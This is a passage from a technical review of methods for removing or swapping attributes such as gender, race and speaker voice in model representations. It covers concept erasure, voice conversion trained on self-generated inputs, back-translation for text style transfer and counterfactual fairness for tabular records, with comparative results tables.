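Akbari and colleagues compared this procedure with a single network trained on the first step's objective alone. Gender and occupation accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off and began to oscillate before erasure was complete. In the same experiment, after erasure with a single four-layer network, neural network probes predicted the attribute no better than chance, while a support vector machine (a classifier that here could draw very intricate boundaries) reached about 80% accuracy. When Akbari and colleagues applied the second step to the same representation, the neural probes reached a similar accuracy, which showed that the first probes had failed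 to learn information that was still there. For their main results, they trained three neural probes and seven support vector machines each time and reported the highest accuracy.

Each round produces a usable representation, so the procedure shows how task accuracy changes as attribute accuracy falls. Obliviator reduced attribute accuracy to chance on every dataset. With frozen BERT representations and no task labels, the best earlier method stopped 8 points above chance on Bias in Bios, and 9 and 12 points above chance on two sets of tweets. The last reductions in attribute accuracy take the longest. In this setting, lowering gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

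How steeply utility falls depends on the data. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race was associated with mood. In the 80% condition, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African-American English. The table gives the accuracy of mood predictions at successive stages of erasure.

| Race accuracy | 50% (no association) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
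| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Erasure lowered mood accuracy by less than one point when mood and race were not associated, but by nearly fifteen in the 80% condition. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to sampling, since a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. But part of the loss would occur even with a perfect estimate. Suppose both moods are equally common and the test tweets have the same skew. A classifier whose predictions are independent of race must label the same share p of tweets happy in both groups. For p between 0.2 and 0.8, at most p + 0.2 of the predictions can be right in the first group and at most 1.2 − p in the second, which averages to 70%. Values of p outside that range give lower accuracy. So even a perfect mood classifier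 would drop to 70% once its output had to be independent of race.

Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from the representations of DeepSeek, a larger language model, reduced occupation accuracy less than erasing it from BERT's. They suggest that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily inherent in the world. That seems to explain the difference between the two models. But where an occupation employs mostly women, making representations fully independent of gender lowers occupation accuracy however good the encoder is.

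### Reconstructing everything except the attribute

Obliviator preserves utility by keeping the HSIC between the erased and original representations high. Idan Simai, Shauli Ravfogel and Uri Shaham object to this in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, an October 2026 preprint. They show that HSIC can be the same for two representations that keep different amounts of information, because it depends on the scale and the kernel. They propose preserving information by reconstruction instead.

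Their method is a conditional autoencoder. A small network e turns R into R′ = e(R), and a second network d must rebuild R from R′ together with the true attribute value. Training minimises

‖R − d(R′, Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(R′, Z).

The decoder receives the attribute separately, so R′ doesn't need to contain it, and the second term penalises R′ if it does. R′ has to contain everything else, or the reconstruction will be poor. Both networks train together on one objective, without an adversarial classifier.

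The theory rests on two assumptions. The first is that R = f(U, Z), where U stands for everything in the representation apart from the attribute and f never maps two different pairs to the same R. The second is that U and Z are independent. Now suppose training succeeds completely, so that R′ is independent of Z and the reconstruction is exact. Because R′ is computed from R and is independent of Z, the information it carries about R is

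I(R; R′) = H(R | Z) − H(R | R′, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Exact reconstruction means that R′ and Z together determine R, so the last term is zero. What remains, H(R | Z), doesn't depend on the encoder, and no other representation computed from R and independent of Z can carry more. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness.

In the example with four points, R′ is the first coordinate. The decoder can rebuild every point exactly by returning (R′, R′) when the attribute is 0 and (R′, −R′) when it is 1. Dropping the second coordinate therefore loses only the attribute.

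Despite what its name suggests, the theorem assumes independence from Z and proves only that no other information is lost. It doesn't show that training reaches either condition, as the preprint acknowledges. The assumption that U and Z are independent also fails in Bias in Bios, where gender and occupation are related. Simai and colleagues tested that kind of failure on artificial data in which one of three hidden factors depended on the attribute to a degree they controlled. Prediction of the attribute stayed at chance throughout, and only the factor related to it became harder to recover.

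They report large gains on real data. The table combines results for gender and occupation from BERT's representations of Bias in Bios.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
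| Obliviator with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Rows from different groups are only roughly comparable because Saillenfest and Lemberger averaged five runs of a standard probe, while Simai and colleagues used a five-layer network and took the highest accuracy of three runs. When Simai and colleagues tested density matching themselves, it fell below their own method's curve. They also picked the best of five training runs, which inflates the absolute figures, but they did so for every method. The autoencoder's lead held for three other language models. At about 57% gender accuracy on DeepSeek, it kept 76% occupation accuracy, while Obliviator kept 50% to 70%.

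Other kinds of probe gave mostly similar results. On Bias in Bios, three of them predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the majority gender. The largest leak was in a set of tweets with balanced race labels, where a neural network probe reached 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3%.

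Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether the erased representation is statistically independent of race, using 20 separate samples of tweets from this set. The test never rejected independence with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it did so in 13 of the 20 samples, when about one would be expected by chance. The erased representation therefore still depends on race, but so weakly that detecting the dependence takes thousands of examples.

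### Converting one attribute value to another

The decoder can also change the attribute. Given R′ and a different value of Z, it estimates the counterfactual representation without requiring a counterfactual input.

On BERT's representations, a gender classifier trained beforehand assigned the new gender to 99.9% of the biographies the autoencoder converted from female to male and 99.5% of those it converted from male to female. An occupation classifier, also trained beforehand, was 78.2% accurate on the converted representations, down from 80.5%. Shifting the average of one group onto the average of the other did about as well on both measures, so a fixed classifier is not a demanding test. The two methods differed more clearly when new classifiers were trained on the converted representations. In Llama-2-7B, these classifiers recovered the original gender with 63.3% accuracy after conversion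 with the autoencoder, compared with 78.1% with no change and 93.8% after the shift of averages. The autoencoder therefore removed much of the original gender but not all of it, and occupation accuracy fell from 56.2% to 49.5%.

Reconstruction errors matter more when a model generates text, because they accumulate from word to word. Simai and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic by converting its hidden state at every step. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to the unaltered model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807, so the output was unusable. They then kept the original state and added only the difference between its "non-toxic" and "toxic" reconstructions. This cut the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074 and raised perplexity only to 3.8.

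Exact conversion also needs an extra assumption, as the four points show. An encoder that keeps the first coordinate converts (1, 1) to (1, −1), while one that keeps the second converts it to (−1, 1). Both satisfy independence and exact reconstruction, and the data give no reason to prefer one. Simai and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that no reshuffling of the values of U leaves their probabilities unchanged. This is hard to check on real data because U is unobserved.

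### Labels and coverage

All of these methods need attribute labels for the examples they learn from. Density matching also needs the attribute to be categorical, so a continuous quantity such as age in years must first be divided into bands. Akbari and colleagues suggest that an existing model could supply missing labels, but they did not test how much its mistakes would weaken erasure. The labels must also match the attribute to be erased. In the tweet experiments, "race" means dialect, so a chance-level score shows only that dialect has become hard to predict. The author's race might still be predictable from the topics they write about.

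The examples must also cover the cases that arise in use. LEACE makes the group averages equal in the data it is fitted to, but they may differ in other data. Suppose an engineer fits LEACE to all four points, where it changes nothing, and then uses the representation in a setting where the first coordinate is always 1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) occur there, so even a linear classifier can read the attribute from the second coordinate. The nonlinear methods have the same weakness because they also estimate dependence from a sample. If the collection contains no telephone recordings, an eraser fitted to it may leave the voice in representations of telephone calls. Fixing this requires more recordings or altered copies of the existing ones.

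## Speech: from fixed voice changes to the model's own conversions

Researchers can also train a network on altered copies of a recording, so that the voice in the input does not reliably indicate the voice the network has to produce. They have compared sources of altered inputs most directly in voice conversion. One team trained the same synthesiser in three ways: on unaltered inputs, on inputs altered by fixed rules, and on inputs the synthesiser had made itself.

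### Rules for changing a voice

The fixed rules in that comparison come from *Neural Analysis and Synthesis* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Its system, NANSY, computes separate features for a recording's pronunciation, pitch, loudness and voice, and a synthesiser then rebuilds the recording from them. The pronunciation features come from a middle layer of wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder trained on 53 languages. In early experiments, the synthesiser could rebuild a recording from these features alone, so they must have contained the pitch and the voice as well as the words. A synthesiser trained this way may make little use of the separate voice features, so if a user later swaps in somebody else's, the output may still sound like the original speaker.

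Choi and colleagues therefore altered each recording before computing its pronunciation features. They used three functions:

- Formant shifting moves the resonances of the vocal tract (formants) up or down.
- Pitch randomisation changes how high the voice is and how widely its pitch varies.
- Random frequency shaping makes some frequency bands louder and others quieter, like an equaliser on a stereo.

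The training target is still the original recording, and the voice features still describe the original speaker. The altered pronunciation features now give information about the voice that is wrong in a different way for each copy, so the synthesiser can lower its error by taking the voice from the voice features instead. For the pitch features, Choi and colleagues left out the pitch change because it would also have removed the melody of the sentence.

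Qian and colleagues, who used these rules to train ContentVec, explain that the rules can change a voice without changing the words because the words depend on the ratios between resonances, while the absolute frequencies reflect more about the speaker. For example, multiplying a vowel's resonances of 500 and 1,500 hertz by 1.2 gives 600 and 1,800 hertz. The ratio is still 3, so a listener should hear the same vowel from what sounds like a smaller person. Qian and colleagues draw one random factor between 1 and 1.4 for the resonances and another for the pitch, and half the time they divide by the factor instead of multiplying.

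Scaling all the resonances by a single factor can't reproduce every difference between two people's voices, though. For example, it doesn't change the accent, and it shifts every vowel by the same proportion.

### Training the encoder on altered voices

NANSY uses its rules to train a synthesiser to ignore the voice information in its pronunciation features. Qian and colleagues used the same rules to train the encoder, so that it could stop encoding the voice at all. They made two altered copies of each recording, hid parts of both, and trained the encoder on two losses.

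The first loss trains the encoder to give the same moment similar representations in both copies, and to give different moments in the same recording different representations. All those moments come from one speaker, so information about the voice doesn't help tell them apart. The second loss trains the model to predict labels for the hidden parts. As the first section explained, those labels come from copies that a separate converter has changed into a single voice, and the predictor receives some speaker information of its own.

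As a baseline, Qian and colleagues retrained HuBERT for another round without any of the measures against speaker information. Speaker identification accuracy was up to 36% lower with ContentVec than with this baseline. Accent was also harder to classify, so ContentVec's training removed more than speaker identity.

They also dropped each measure in turn and tested how often the representation confused similar speech sounds from different speakers. The error rate was 7.20% for the retrained HuBERT and 6.32% for the full method. It was 6.92% without the converted labels, 6.93% without the altered copies and their loss, and 7.08% without the speaker information for the predictor. All three measures helped by similar amounts. This test scores speech sounds, so it doesn't show how much of the voice each measure removed. Some of the voice remained, since Torres and colleagues later recovered a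 good deal of the speaker's identity from ContentVec's representation.

### A synthesiser that makes its own inputs

Neekhara and colleagues returned to a frozen encoder, f, and replaced the fixed rules partway through training. Their synthesiser takes content features from f, along with a speaker embedding, a list of 192 numbers that a second frozen network computes to describe a voice. The synthesiser produces a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and a separate program turns the spectrogram into audio.

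For the first 100,000 training steps, they alter the inputs with NANSY's rules. After that, each step runs as follows.

1. Take a recording x and, at random, a recording by a different speaker. Compute the second speaker's embedding, s′.
2. Have the current synthesiser G re-speak x in that voice: x_p = G(f(x), s′).
3. Run the frozen encoder on the result to get f(x_p).
4. Train the synthesiser to rebuild x from f(x_p) and the embedding s of x's own speaker. The next step uses the updated synthesiser.

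If the synthesiser copies the voice it finds in f(x_p), it produces a mixture of two people and its error goes up. Copying also becomes less useful as training continues, because a better synthesiser leaves less of the original voice in x_p and the embedding s becomes the only good source for it. Back-translation, which Subramanian and colleagues used on text, similarly uses the model's own output only as input and real data as the target.

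Pitch needs separate treatment because a high or low average pitch can reveal who is speaking. Neekhara and colleagues subtract each speaker's average pitch and divide by that speaker's typical variation, which preserves the sentence's intonation.

### The three-way comparison

Neekhara and colleagues trained three versions of the synthesiser on 360 hours of English speech from 904 people, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. They then made 200 conversions into the voices of ten people who were not in the training data, using ten seconds of speech from each.

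| Training inputs | Speaker-verification error | Similarity to target, listeners (1–5) | Naturalness, listeners (1–5) | Phoneme errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 28.9% | 2.21 ± 0.08 | 3.95 ± 0.05 | 5.5% |
| Fixed rules | 6.0% | 3.65 ± 0.07 | 3.97 ± 0.06 | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules, then self-generated | 3.4% | 3.74 ± 0.07 | 4.06 ± 0.06 | 5.1% |
| Real recordings | 2.6% | 4.36 ± 0.08 | 4.30 ± 0.08 | – |

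The verification figure is an equal error rate, as in the first section, but here lower is better because the verifier should match the converted audio to the target speaker instead of the original speaker.

Most of the improvement came from altering the inputs at all, which cut the error from 28.9% to 6.0%. Self-generated inputs then closed about three quarters of the remaining gap to real recordings. But listeners' similarity ratings for the last two versions differ by only 0.09 points, with overlapping intervals, so they don't clearly favour either. Both ratings are well below the 4.36 that listeners gave to two real recordings of the same person, while recordings of two different people got 1.77. The verifier is a different network from the one that computes the speaker embedding, but both learned to tell speakers apart, so they may well miss the same things.

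The three versions ranked in the same order by verifier error on other English speech. The errors were 19.1%, 4.4% and 3.0% for speakers from the training data, and 25.2%, 8.5% and 4.3% for speakers from VCTK, a separate collection. With self-generated inputs, phoneme errors on VCTK fell from 7.6% to 7.4%, but character errors rose from 3.1% to 3.8%. Neekhara and colleagues give no margin of error for the verifier's figures, and ten target voices is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the same order across test sets.

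When the content features and the embedding came from the same VCTK recording, the three versions had nearly equal errors of 4.6%, 4.3% and 4.2%. So the version trained on unaltered inputs can produce the right voice, but it fails when the features and embedding come from different speakers, evidently because it takes much of the voice from the content features.

Because the encoder stayed frozen, its features kept the original voice, and self-generated inputs only taught the synthesiser to ignore it.

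*USM-VC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the features directly. It averages many speakers' versions of each speech sound, rebuilds every frame as a blend of these averages, and adds back part of the original frame for detail. In a conversion system that used HuBERT's features, this raised similarity to the target speaker from 0.403 to 0.732 and kept word errors at about 2%. Replacing the features with softmax speech units, which give the probability of each speech unit in each frame, raised similarity slightly more, to 0.773, but doubled the word errors. The part of the original frame that USM-VC adds back can still carry some of the original speaker's voice, so the method probably reduces the speaker information without removing it completely.

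### Speakers of other languages

Neekhara and colleagues also tested the English-trained synthesisers on CSS10, which has one speaker for each of ten languages. The table gives speaker-verification errors.

| Conversion | Unaltered inputs | Fixed rules | Self-generated inputs | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speech into a CSS10 voice | 24.6% | 15.8% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
| CSS10 speech into another CSS10 voice | 30.9% | 20.3% | 18.4% | 4.1% |
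| CSS10 speech into an English speaker's voice | 26.2% | 9.8% | 7.0% | 2.6% |

The methods rank in the same order again, but self-generated inputs have a smaller advantage. Compared with fixed rules, they cut the error by 20%, 9% and 29% here, down from 43% on unseen English speakers, and the best figures are still far from those for real recordings. For CSS10 speech converted to an English speaker's voice, phoneme errors also rose from 23.8% to 25.4%.

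These results fit the concern that a model can vary only what it has learned to vary. During training, the synthesiser made only English speech in the voices of its English training speakers, so its altered inputs never covered the voices in CSS10. Another possible explanation is that the speaker embedding describes these voices less accurately, which would hurt all three versions.

Further training on CSS10 lowered the three errors to 4.4%, 4.4% and 4.8%. The ten CSS10 speakers were then part of the training data, so the first two figures are weak evidence of how well the method handles unfamiliar voices. Phoneme errors for conversions between CSS10 speakers also fell, from 23.7% to 18.9%, which suggests that the method can adapt to a new language without transcripts.

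### Why the loop starts with fixed rules

Neekhara and colleagues say the first 100,000 steps give the loop a reasonable starting point, but they don't report a run without those steps. A toy model devised for this report suggests that the starting point could determine whether the loop works at all.

Suppose a voice is a single number. The original speaker's number is v and the new speaker's is u, and across speakers both have variance 1. The content features of an altered recording carry p parts of the original voice and q parts of the new one:

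c = pv + qu.

The speaker embedding s also gives the original voice, with a random error of variance 0.1. Retraining the synthesiser means finding the best estimate of v from c and s together. That estimate weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The embedding's precision is 10. Dividing c by p gives v plus an error of (q/p)u, so the precision of the content features is P = (p/q)². What is known about voices in general adds 1. The best estimate is then

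v̂ = [(P/p)c + 10s] / (11 + P).

The retrained synthesiser now makes the next round of altered inputs. It reads an unaltered recording, whose features contain v in full, together with an embedding of a new speaker u. Ignoring the error in that second embedding, its output has

new p = (P/p)/(11 + P) and new q = 10/(11 + P).

Starting from two different pairs of values gives opposite results.

| Round | First start: p | First start: q | Second start: p | Second start: q |
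|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |

From the first starting point, the original voice almost disappears within three rounds. The content features are unreliable enough that the synthesiser takes part of the voice from the embedding. This puts more of the new voice into the next inputs, which makes the content features even less reliable. From the second starting point, the altered recording is nearly a copy of the original. Its features have a precision of 400, against 10 for the embedding, so the synthesiser learns to copy the voice from them. The next inputs are even closer to the original, and the loop ends up just copying the recording.

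Retraining leaves p and q unchanged at a balance point between the two, where p ≈ 0.94 and q = 0.1. At that point q equals the variance of the embedding's error, so a less accurate embedding would need a stronger alteration to start the loop. A synthesiser trained only on unaltered inputs would probably be on the copying side. A completely untrained one would also be useless, but because its output wouldn't contain the words. Fixed rules only need to move the synthesiser past the balance point, after which it can improve by itself.

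The toy model leaves out the words, and it retrains the synthesiser fully in every round, whereas the real one changes a little at each step. In the toy model, only p and q affect the result, whichever converter made the altered recording. An outside converter whose output contained 0.36 parts of the original voice and 0.67 of the new one would bring a synthesiser to 0.07 in a single round. Neekhara and colleagues did not train a version on the output of a fixed outside converter, so their results can't separate the benefit of using the current model from the benefit of using any neural converter.

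### Conversions from a separate model

In *PseudoVC*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare training a voice converter on another converter's outputs with training it on recordings altered by fixed rules. They first train a converter on inputs altered by a fixed rule, then freeze it and use it to convert every training recording into 25 other voices. A new converter of similar design learns to recover the original recording from these versions. The other arms of the experiment use 25 rule-altered versions of each recording instead, with everything else the same. The results cover 4,800 conversions.

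| Training inputs | Word errors | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.1% | 0.736 |
| Frequency warping | 6.5% | 0.758 |
| NANSY's rules | 6.7% | 0.765 |
| Spectrogram resizing | 6.7% | 0.751 |
| Conversions by the model trained with frequency warping | 6.4% | 0.776 |
| Conversions by the model trained with NANSY's rules | 6.5% | 0.778 |
| Conversions by the model trained with spectrogram resizing | 6.7% | 0.780 |

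Every set of conversions gave better similarity than every fixed rule, without clearly increasing word errors. The differences are small, and Cao and colleagues report no margins of error. Cao and colleagues suggest that the converted voices were more useful because they were more varied and natural. On a plot of speaker embeddings, the converted voices lay close to real voices, while recordings altered by NANSY's rules lay far from them.

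This is in effect one iteration of Neekhara and colleagues' loop. A converter trained on fixed rules generates the inputs for training the next one and is not updated afterwards. Some of the advantage that Neekhara and colleagues found could therefore come from neural conversion itself rather than from using the current model.

The models trained on the three frozen converters' output were also almost equally good, although the converters differed in quality, with similarity scores of 0.751, 0.758 and 0.765. The weakest converter produced the best model. If better conversions made much better training inputs, as the argument for the loop assumes, the strongest converter should have done so. But the three converters were close in quality, and a loop that runs for hundreds of thousands of steps might improve conversions well beyond that range.

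Cao and colleagues' content encoder also includes a small network that reduces the features from WavLM, an encoder similar to HuBERT, before the synthesiser receives them. This network could learn to discard the voice, which a fully frozen encoder cannot do. Their tests measured only the converted audio, so they don't show whether the network learned to do this.

Liu (2024), in *Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers*, had already used an outside converter at a much larger scale, training the Seed-VC system on about 101,000 hours of speech. A public converter, OpenVoiceV2, changes the voice in each recording, and an encoder computes content features from the result. The synthesiser then has to rebuild part of the original recording from these features and an unaltered stretch of the same recording, which serves as a sample of the voice.

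The finished system outperformed OpenVoice, the converter that had altered its inputs, with similarity to the target voice of 0.868 compared with 0.755 and word errors of 12.0% compared with 15.5%. It could do so because the converter supplied only the training inputs, while the targets were real speech. How much the altered inputs contributed is unclear, because Liu reports no version without them and leaves comparing converters to future work. The voice sample clearly mattered, since similarity fell to 0.795 when the system had only a speaker embedding.

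*SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used Seed-VC in turn to generate training inputs, making six converted versions of each recording in a Mandarin collection of 218 speakers. SynthVC learns to turn each converted version back into the original speaker's voice. It is designed to be fast enough for live conversation, and its main version has a delay of 77 milliseconds. Its similarity score was 0.626, slightly above Seed-VC's 0.611, but it got 6.3% of characters wrong, compared with Seed-VC's 2.3%. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher similarity to an easier task, since SynthVC converts only to a fixed set of speakers and Seed-VC has to handle anyone.

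SynthVC keeps the voice in the encoder's representation because a decoder must be able to rebuild the original recording from it without separate speaker information. A network between the encoder and the decoder then replaces one voice with another. Guo and colleagues tested the system without this network, and separately with a different way of training the decoder, but neither test changed the source of the inputs.

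*Zero-VC* (2026) offers a more useful comparison. It measures how much of the original voice survives in the altered audio, much like p in the toy model. Recordings altered by the method from LSCodec, a speech codec, scored 0.704 for similarity to the original speaker. The converter from Seed-VC reduced this to 0.411 but distorted the pitch contour. The third option was a speaker anonymiser, a program that hides who is speaking. A converter trained on its output kept the least of the original voice and came closest to the target, although the anonymised audio itself had a relatively high word error rate. So the choice of outside converter can matter a good deal, even though Cao and colleagues got similar results from three similar converters.

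Conversions don't always help. *SITA* (2026) describes a way to learn representations of words in tonal languages, where pitch can change what a word means. The training used fixed changes to the sound together with conversions by FreeVC, a public converter. When the model was retrained without the conversions and everything else stayed the same, results on some word-matching tests got worse, but the conversions brought no consistent benefit. The main result, matching the same word across male and female speakers, did not depend on them. The paper suggests that the converter may have introduced artefacts, although the converted clips were close to the originals in an audit.

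### Newer uses of a model's own conversions

Researchers have continued to use self-generated speech since Neekhara and colleagues' work, though for somewhat different purposes. *SelfTTS* (2026) describes a speech synthesiser that takes the voice from one recording and the emotion from another. After ordinary training, the model regenerates some of its training recordings in other voices while keeping the emotion. These versions replace a fixed share of each batch given to the emotion encoder, so the encoder receives the same emotion in many voices. Changing the inputs to an encoder whose output should not depend on the speaker is closer to erasing the voice than training a synthesiser to ignore it is.

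Like Neekhara and colleagues' loop, this one starts only once the model can already convert voices. Changing the emotion while keeping the voice is harder because the model can't control how long each sound lasts. Sad speech, for example, would come out at the wrong speed. The designers therefore swap only the voices, so the model's limits determine which alterations the encoder receives.

*MeanVoiceFlow* (Kaneko, Kameoka and colleagues, 2026) uses self-generated inputs to make training resemble actual use. Its converter turns noise into speech in a single step, guided by content features and a speaker embedding. In use, it starts from a mixture of 95% noise and 5% source recording, because a little of the source helps preserve the words. Earlier systems of this kind trained on pure noise, so they received the mixture only in use.

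Training on the mixture requires the same sentence in a different voice, but the training data has no such pairs. Kaneko and colleagues therefore have the current model generate the second voice from the content of a recording and another speaker's embedding. They stop the conversion partway, which leaves a mixture of noise and speech in the other voice, and the model then learns to produce the original recording from that mixture. Half of each batch uses these inputs and the other half uses pure noise, which keeps training stable.

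They compared training with and without the self-generated mixtures. The mixtures improved the best scores for both speech quality and similarity to the target, and made the converter less sensitive to the exact proportion of noise. Character errors barely changed. Among recent work, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of self-generated inputs, but the alternative was pure noise, so it didn't test any other kind of altered speech. The content features also came from the original recording in both cases. If they contain traces of the speaker's voice, this training doesn't teach the model to ignore them.

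## Text, records and images: swapping the attribute with a trained generator

To change an attribute of a text, such as turning an enthusiastic restaurant review into a disappointed one, methods usually use a trained generator that rewrites the whole input with a different attribute value. Text has no simple scaling operation comparable to a pitch shift, and a list of word swaps changes only the words on the list. The same approach works for personal records and photographs, although the generator is then often a separate, pretrained model.

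### Rewriting a review and recovering the original

Subramanian and colleagues replaced adversarial training with back-translation. An encoder f maps a review x to a representation f(x), and a decoder d generates a review from f(x) and a requested attribute value. The training data contains no pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment. For example, it has no negative version of a positive review that begins "frozen hot chocolate with peanut butter cups = amazing". The model therefore has to generate its own pairs.

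1. Draw an attribute value Z′ at random, say "negative".
2. Have the current model rewrite the review with that value. The finished model's version begins "frozen hot chocolate with peanut butter? horrible."
3. Feed the rewrite to the encoder, and give the decoder the result together with the true value Z, "positive".
4. Update the model so that the original review becomes more probable. A decoder that copies "horrible" gets a high loss.

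The full loss has two terms:

L = λ_AE · average of [−log p(x | f(x_c), Z)] + λ_BT · average of [−log p(x | f(x′), Z)].

Here p is the probability that the decoder gives to the original review, x′ = d(f(x), Z′) is the rewrite, and x_c is a copy of the review in which a fixed rule has dropped some words and shuffled others. The first term uses a fixed perturbation and the second a self-generated input. Subramanian and colleagues keep λ_BT at 1 and lower λ_AE from 1 to 0 over the first 300,000 updates, so they phase out the fixed rule gradually, whereas the speech loop in SelfVC switches to self-generated inputs all at once.

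Early rewrites are poor, which helps training. If x′ has lost nearly everything in x, the label is the only useful input the decoder receives. Suppose the decoder must choose between "amazing" and "horrible", which are equally common. Its average loss on that word is at least 1 bit without the label but can be close to zero with it, so the decoder learns to use the label before it can rewrite anything well. Once the rewrites are good, the label is still the only reliable guide to the mood of x, because Z′ was random and the mood of x′ is unrelated to that of x.

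The model can also learn to copy its input, as in the toy model for speech. Subramanian and colleagues found that this happened quickly unless they reduced the detail in the encoder's output by merging each run of five word vectors into one, keeping only the largest value in each position.

### What back-translation added

They tested the components by removing or adding them. In the table, accuracy is how often a classifier finds the requested sentiment in the rewrite. Overlap is a BLEU score, which counts shared short sequences of words. It compares the rewrite with the original for full reviews, and with a person's rewrite for short sentences.

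| Version | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: overlap | Short sentences: accuracy | Short sentences: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 87% | 54.5 | 80% | 25.8 |
| Without back-translation | 86% | 32.8 | 69% | 16.4 |
| With an adversarial classifier added | 86% | 45.5 | 78% | 25.1 |
| Without attention | 93% | 25.4 | 80% | 22.1 |
| Without attention or back-translation | 90% | 26.0 | 71% | 15.7 |

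(Attention lets the decoder consult the encoder's output position by position.)

Without back-translation, the model learns only from the fixed noise, so the first two rows roughly compare fixed inputs with self-generated ones. On short sentences, the self-generated inputs improved both figures substantially. On full reviews, random word dropping was enough to make the decoder follow the label, but the model learned much less about what to leave unchanged. Adding the adversarial classifier lowered all four figures, but only the overlap on full reviews fell by much. The smaller differences may be noise.

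This training doesn't penalise sentiment in f(x), and Subramanian and colleagues accept that it may stay there, since the decoder only has to "overwrite" it. This encoder is trained, unlike the frozen one in SelfVC, so it could learn to drop the sentiment. But keeping it probably helps the decoder identify which words to replace. The paper's probe figures come from the adversarial system, so they don't show how much sentiment this encoder keeps.

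The rewrites also change more than the attribute. To turn a man's review into a woman's, the model changed "my wife" to "my husband", but also changed the recommendation from "india garden" to "the veggie burrito". In a social media post, a beard that made someone look like a Viking became hair that made them look like a mermaid. The model learns from labels alone, so anything that tends to accompany the label can count as part of the attribute. An encoder trained to treat such pairs as equivalent would learn to discard the food along with the gender. Gender was hard to change convincingly. A classifier found the requested gender in only 59% of rewritten restaurant reviews, compared with the 50% expected from copying the originals unchanged.

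Melnyk, dos Santos and colleagues were already training a rewriter to undo its own rewrites in 2017, in *Improved Neural Text Attribute Transfer with Non-parallel Data*. They also trained it to make the new sentiment recognisable to a classifier that reads the rewritten text. On restaurant reviews, sentiment accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 86.5% for an earlier system with adversarial classifiers. The share of rewrites that kept at least one noun from the original rose from 38.3% to 77.1%, but one of the training losses rewards keeping nouns, so this measure favours their method. The text also became less natural, with perplexity rising from 27 to 80.

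*RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026), a strong recent method, relies on outside generators. It translates English sentences into Chinese or German and back, using translation systems that Liu and Koehn trained beforehand on hundreds of millions of sentence pairs. The round trip keeps most of the content but flattens the style, and a language model then learns to turn the flattened sentence back into the original. The target is still real text, as in back-translation, but the inputs no longer change as the model learns. The method also sends every new input through the translators before the language model reads it, which raised style accuracy in all four styles tested, including expert medical prose and Shakespearean English. The removal therefore happens outside the language model, which can't use any style the round trip has removed.

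Other researchers still use the model's own rewrites, but they score them. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model and then training it with reinforcement learning. The reward depends partly on how closely each word of the rewrite matches the meaning of some word in the source.

### Personal records with the sensitive attribute swapped

*DualFair* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains an encoder to give a record and its rewritten version the same representation, which none of the text methods above does. It works on tables of personal records, with gender or race as the unwanted attribute. It first trains a generator, a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a slightly random description and rebuilds the record from it.

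1. The generator's encoder turns a record x into a description u.
2. The encoder also trains against an adversarial classifier that predicts gender from u.
3. A decoder rebuilds x from u and the true gender.
4. The decoder also produces a counterfactual x′ from u and the other gender. Converting x′ back to the first gender should return x.

After 600 passes through the data, Han and colleagues stop training the generator and train a separate encoder for the final representation. The generator's counterfactuals therefore come from outside the new encoder and don't adapt to what it has learned.

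The new encoder trains on three losses. An alignment loss penalises the distance between the representations of x and x′. A distribution loss pushes the representations of women and of men towards the same bell-shaped distribution. The third loss is meant to preserve useful information, and trains the network to predict a record's representation from that of an altered copy in which half of the non-sensitive values come from another person's record.

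The counterfactuals are only as good as the adversarial training in step 2, and such training has a poor record. If u still contains the gender, the decoder can ignore the label and return x unchanged, and this copy passes the round-trip test in step 4 perfectly. A generator can also pass the test by hiding details of x inside x′. To check the counterfactuals, Han and colleagues trained an income predictor on them alone. It reached an AUC of 0.89 on real records, compared with 0.91 after training on real records. This shows that the counterfactuals kept useful information, but unchanged copies would have passed the check too.

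The table gives their results on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The group gap is the difference between men and women in the rate of high-income predictions. The counterfactual gap is the average difference in predicted probability between a record and its counterfactual.

| Income predictor works from | AUC | Group gap | Counterfactual gap |
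|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.906 | 0.193 | 0.081 |
| Original records plus counterfactuals | 0.902 | 0.161 | 0.057 |
| A representation from adversarial training (LAFTR) | 0.894 | 0.173 | 0.075 |
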